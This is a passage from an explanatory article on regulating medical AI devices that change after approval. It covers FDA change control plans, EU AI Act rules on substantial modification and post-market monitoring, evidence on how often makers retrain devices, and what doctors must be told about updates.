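| New sources of data, or limited new inputs | Accepting results from a new laboratory system, or adding the patient's age |
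| Use in a particular group within the approved population | A version retrained for patients with kidney disease |

A plan cannot change a device's intended use, so the developer couldn't use one to make the readmission tool diagnose sepsis. FDA also thinks it could rarely judge in advance whether a device would stay safe if its maker changed the conditions or patients it is meant for. In the imaging example, the maker wants to pair a new version of the software with a different dose of the drug used to make tumours visible. The plan doesn't include this change, so the maker needs a new submission.

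FDA does not intend to review changes again if a maker made them properly under a plan. When the maker next submits the device for another reason, it should summarise those changes so that reviewers know how the device now performs. Until then, a competitor that wants to show its product is equivalent must compare it with the version FDA cleared before any planned changes. This prevents successive approvals from relying on versions FDA has never examined, but it also means the competitor need not match later improvements.

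### Automatic and site-specific updates

The guidance covers automatic model updates, which FDA also calls continuous learning. Makers have to state in the plan whether people or software will implement each change, and how often changes will happen, from once a year to continuously. FDA says only that it "will consider" plans for automatic updates. It recognises that they are more complicated and suggests that makers limit how far the updates can go.

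Developers can still run a fixed test on each automatic update before it reaches patients. But frequent updates leave few fresh, labelled cases for each test, so the FDA's recommendations are much easier to follow for systems updated in quarterly batches than for systems that learn during use.

Plans can also allow copies of a device to change in different ways, for example to suit one hospital or one patient. FDA calls these local adaptations, and they produce the synchronic variation that Hatherley and Sparrow describe. The maker has to explain which local conditions justify a change. It would also need to test each copy on patients at the hospital using it, since a national average could hide a copy that is failing.

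### FDA's work in 2026

Change control plans deal mainly with changes a manufacturer chooses to make. FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including monitoring their performance after sale, has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finalising it a top priority for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the same year.

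On 18 August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency recognises in the paper that changes to a device's prompts, the documents it retrieves or its safety filters can change the device, as can changes to its model. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

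Many of these devices will depend on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that another company may own and update. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that makers may have to monitor the foundation model as well as their own. If a supplier replaced its model, as OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the device could start failing on different patients even though its maker had changed nothing. The FDA's request for feedback sets no policy, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

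Another change in 2026 means these rules cover less software. In January, FDA revised its guidance on *clinical decision support*, software that helps health professionals make decisions and that can fall outside the legal definition of a device. The earlier guidance included automation bias and the urgency of a doctor's decision as factors. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the new guidance drops both, so doctors can use a wider range of software that doesn't count as a device. If the readmission tool fell outside the definition, its developer could retrain it without a plan or a submission.

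### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems used to screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness and prioritise emergency patients. They also include AI in products that EU law already requires an independent body to check for safety, such as medical devices. A programming tool like Cursor's Tab is not classed as high-risk.

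Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

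Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documents for the first assessment. Those documents must describe in detail the planned changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

This is close to the American plan, but the reviewer may be different. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan. In Europe, an independent body usually checks AI in medical devices, but providers of most other high-risk systems assess their own. A company that sells a continually learning tool for screening job applicants could therefore write its own list of permitted changes and decide whether the list was good enough.

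Article 15 deals with *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The provider must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible in any system that keeps learning. This appears to cover the error amplification that Adam and colleagues describe, although the article does not specify how to prevent it.

Under Article 72, providers must also run a *post-market monitoring* system that collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's life. Their monitoring plan is part of the technical documents. Hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks they find.

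None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet, because a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when the duties start generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives some providers a reason to leave an old model unchanged even if its performance is falling.

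The AI Act's treatment of medical devices may change again. In December 2025, as part of a separate revision of the device rules, the European Commission proposed moving devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly. EU device law would still require makers to monitor their products and get significant changes approved, but the Act's exception for planned changes would no longer apply to devices automatically.

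The UK device regulator and its US and Canadian counterparts published non-binding guiding principles for change control plans in 2023. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American officials were still discussing how to regulate generative AI in October 2026. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has issued guidance meant to make countries' rules on such plans for software more consistent.

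### How often makers retrain approved devices

Few makers appear to have used the freedom to retrain. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined the public records of AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Makers reported retraining the model on new data for fewer than 2% of the devices, and reported new functions or new marketing claims for nearly a quarter.

The true share of retrained devices could be higher. Makers don't have to file a new submission for minor changes or for changes made under a plan, so some retraining would not appear in these records. The count also predates FDA's final guidance on plans. Even so, the count suggests that most clinicians have been using locked models.

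Wu and colleagues also tested models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. AUC fell by as much as 0.18 at new hospitals. Retraining on local data raised it by up to 0.23, but the retrained models then did significantly worse at the original hospital. A manufacturer that must sell one version to everyone may therefore have to choose which hospitals it serves best. This is the strongest practical argument for site-specific plans, although the evidence comes from a single task.

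In 2024 five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published a joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, which advises hospitals to re-evaluate AI tools at least once a year and to continuously monitor any that keep learning. The Mayo Clinic's yearly reviews would meet the yearly standard, but its artery algorithm had been crashing more and more often for months before one of those reviews revealed the cause.

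### The dispute over approving changes in advance

In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (*Science*, 2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should put monitoring ahead of approving planned changes. They doubted that locking a model makes it safe, because a locked model is also used on new kinds of patients. In their view, regulators should care most about whether a system stays reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly, regardless of how it came to behave that way.

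The hospital evidence supports much of this. Nobody writing a retraining plan would have anticipated the harmful changes in test orders that the Toronto study found. Of the two approaches, only monitoring can find failures in a model that nobody has changed.

But monitoring detects a failure only after it has affected patients, and detecting one in a small group of patients can take months. A test before release can catch some failures without exposing patients to them. A plan also requires the maker to choose the pass marks before seeing the results, when it is less tempted to choose ones that a favoured version would meet.

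The two sides differ mainly in emphasis. FDA's guidance asks makers to include plans for real-world monitoring where applicable, and Babic and colleagues do not propose abolishing approval. For a tool that retrains every quarter on reliable labels that arrive quickly, makers can rely mainly on testing before release. A generative system with open-ended uses is harder to test in advance, so FDA's interest in relying more on monitoring there is understandable. Relying more on monitoring would be riskier for uses where outcomes arrive late or where treatment hides the model's mistakes.

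Gerke, Babic and colleagues argue in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software as medical device* (2020) that regulators should assess the whole system in which a product works, including the people who use it, rather than the product alone. The CAJA experiment supports this view, because a regulator who tested Marvin alone would have approved the incompatible update that made players do worse. But testing people and software together after every update would be slow and expensive, and the results from one hospital might not hold at another.

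Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, objects to applying device law to models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes his proposal that Congress create a separate framework to regulate these models without treating them as commercial devices. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the idea. A hospital that built its own model can inspect the training data and talk to the users, which makes frequent local updates easier to manage. But it is also judging its own work, so a separate framework would need some outside check.

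A more fundamental objection is that using a system that learns from patients while treating them amounts to research on them. In *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a strong initial case for regulating continuous learning as medical research and treating the patients involved as research subjects. Ethics committees would then normally review the learning, and patients might have to consent to it.

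US rules define research roughly as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A model that updates on one patient's data to predict better for the next fits part of this description. One could reply that hospitals have always learned from past patients, and that much of this counts as quality improvement rather than research. A local update might also produce nothing useful outside that hospital.

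The reply is most convincing when a developer trains a candidate model on existing records and tests it before anyone relies on it. It is weaker when the system tries different recommendations on patients to see which works best, because then the learning itself affects their care. Requiring consent could also disadvantage groups that refuse more often than others, because the model would learn less about them and might fail on them more.

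### What users have to be told

The most useful rule for the doctor with the readmission tool would require the developer to tell her that the errors had moved to elderly patients. Some existing rules come close to this.

| Rule | What it provides for users | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US statute, section 515C | FDA may require labelling for safe use as the device changes, and notification if it does not work as intended under the plan | Only if FDA imposes the requirement |
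| FDA guidance on change control plans | A label that says the device has a plan, describes changes already made and summarises current performance | No, but a maker has to follow what it promised in its plan |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions that state the system's accuracy, known risks and any changes planned in advance | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | A notice to organisations using the system if the provider has to correct, withdraw or disable it because it breaks the rules | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply |

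FDA suggests that makers tell users about changes through updated instructions or a version history, which would resemble the update cards that Hatherley discusses. The recommended label describes the data behind a change and how the device performs now, but it does not have to list the kinds of case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A doctor could therefore read a label that follows FDA's advice and still not know about these new errors.

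The instructions required by the AI Act must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people where appropriate. If the developer of the readmission tool reported results by age, the doctor might notice that performance for elderly patients had fallen. The hospital would have to pass the new instructions on to her, because the Act addresses them to the organisation that uses the system, and she would have to compare them with the old ones herself. The comparison would not reveal the new errors if they fell on a group that nobody had thought to report separately.

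Frequent updates make even good notices hard to use. A device that changed once a day would add about 90 entries to its version history each quarter. The maker could instead notify doctors only when a version crossed a limit, such as a 2% rate of new errors in any listed group, measured against the last version doctors were told about. If each version were compared only with the one before it, many small changes could add up to a large change in errors without triggering a warning.
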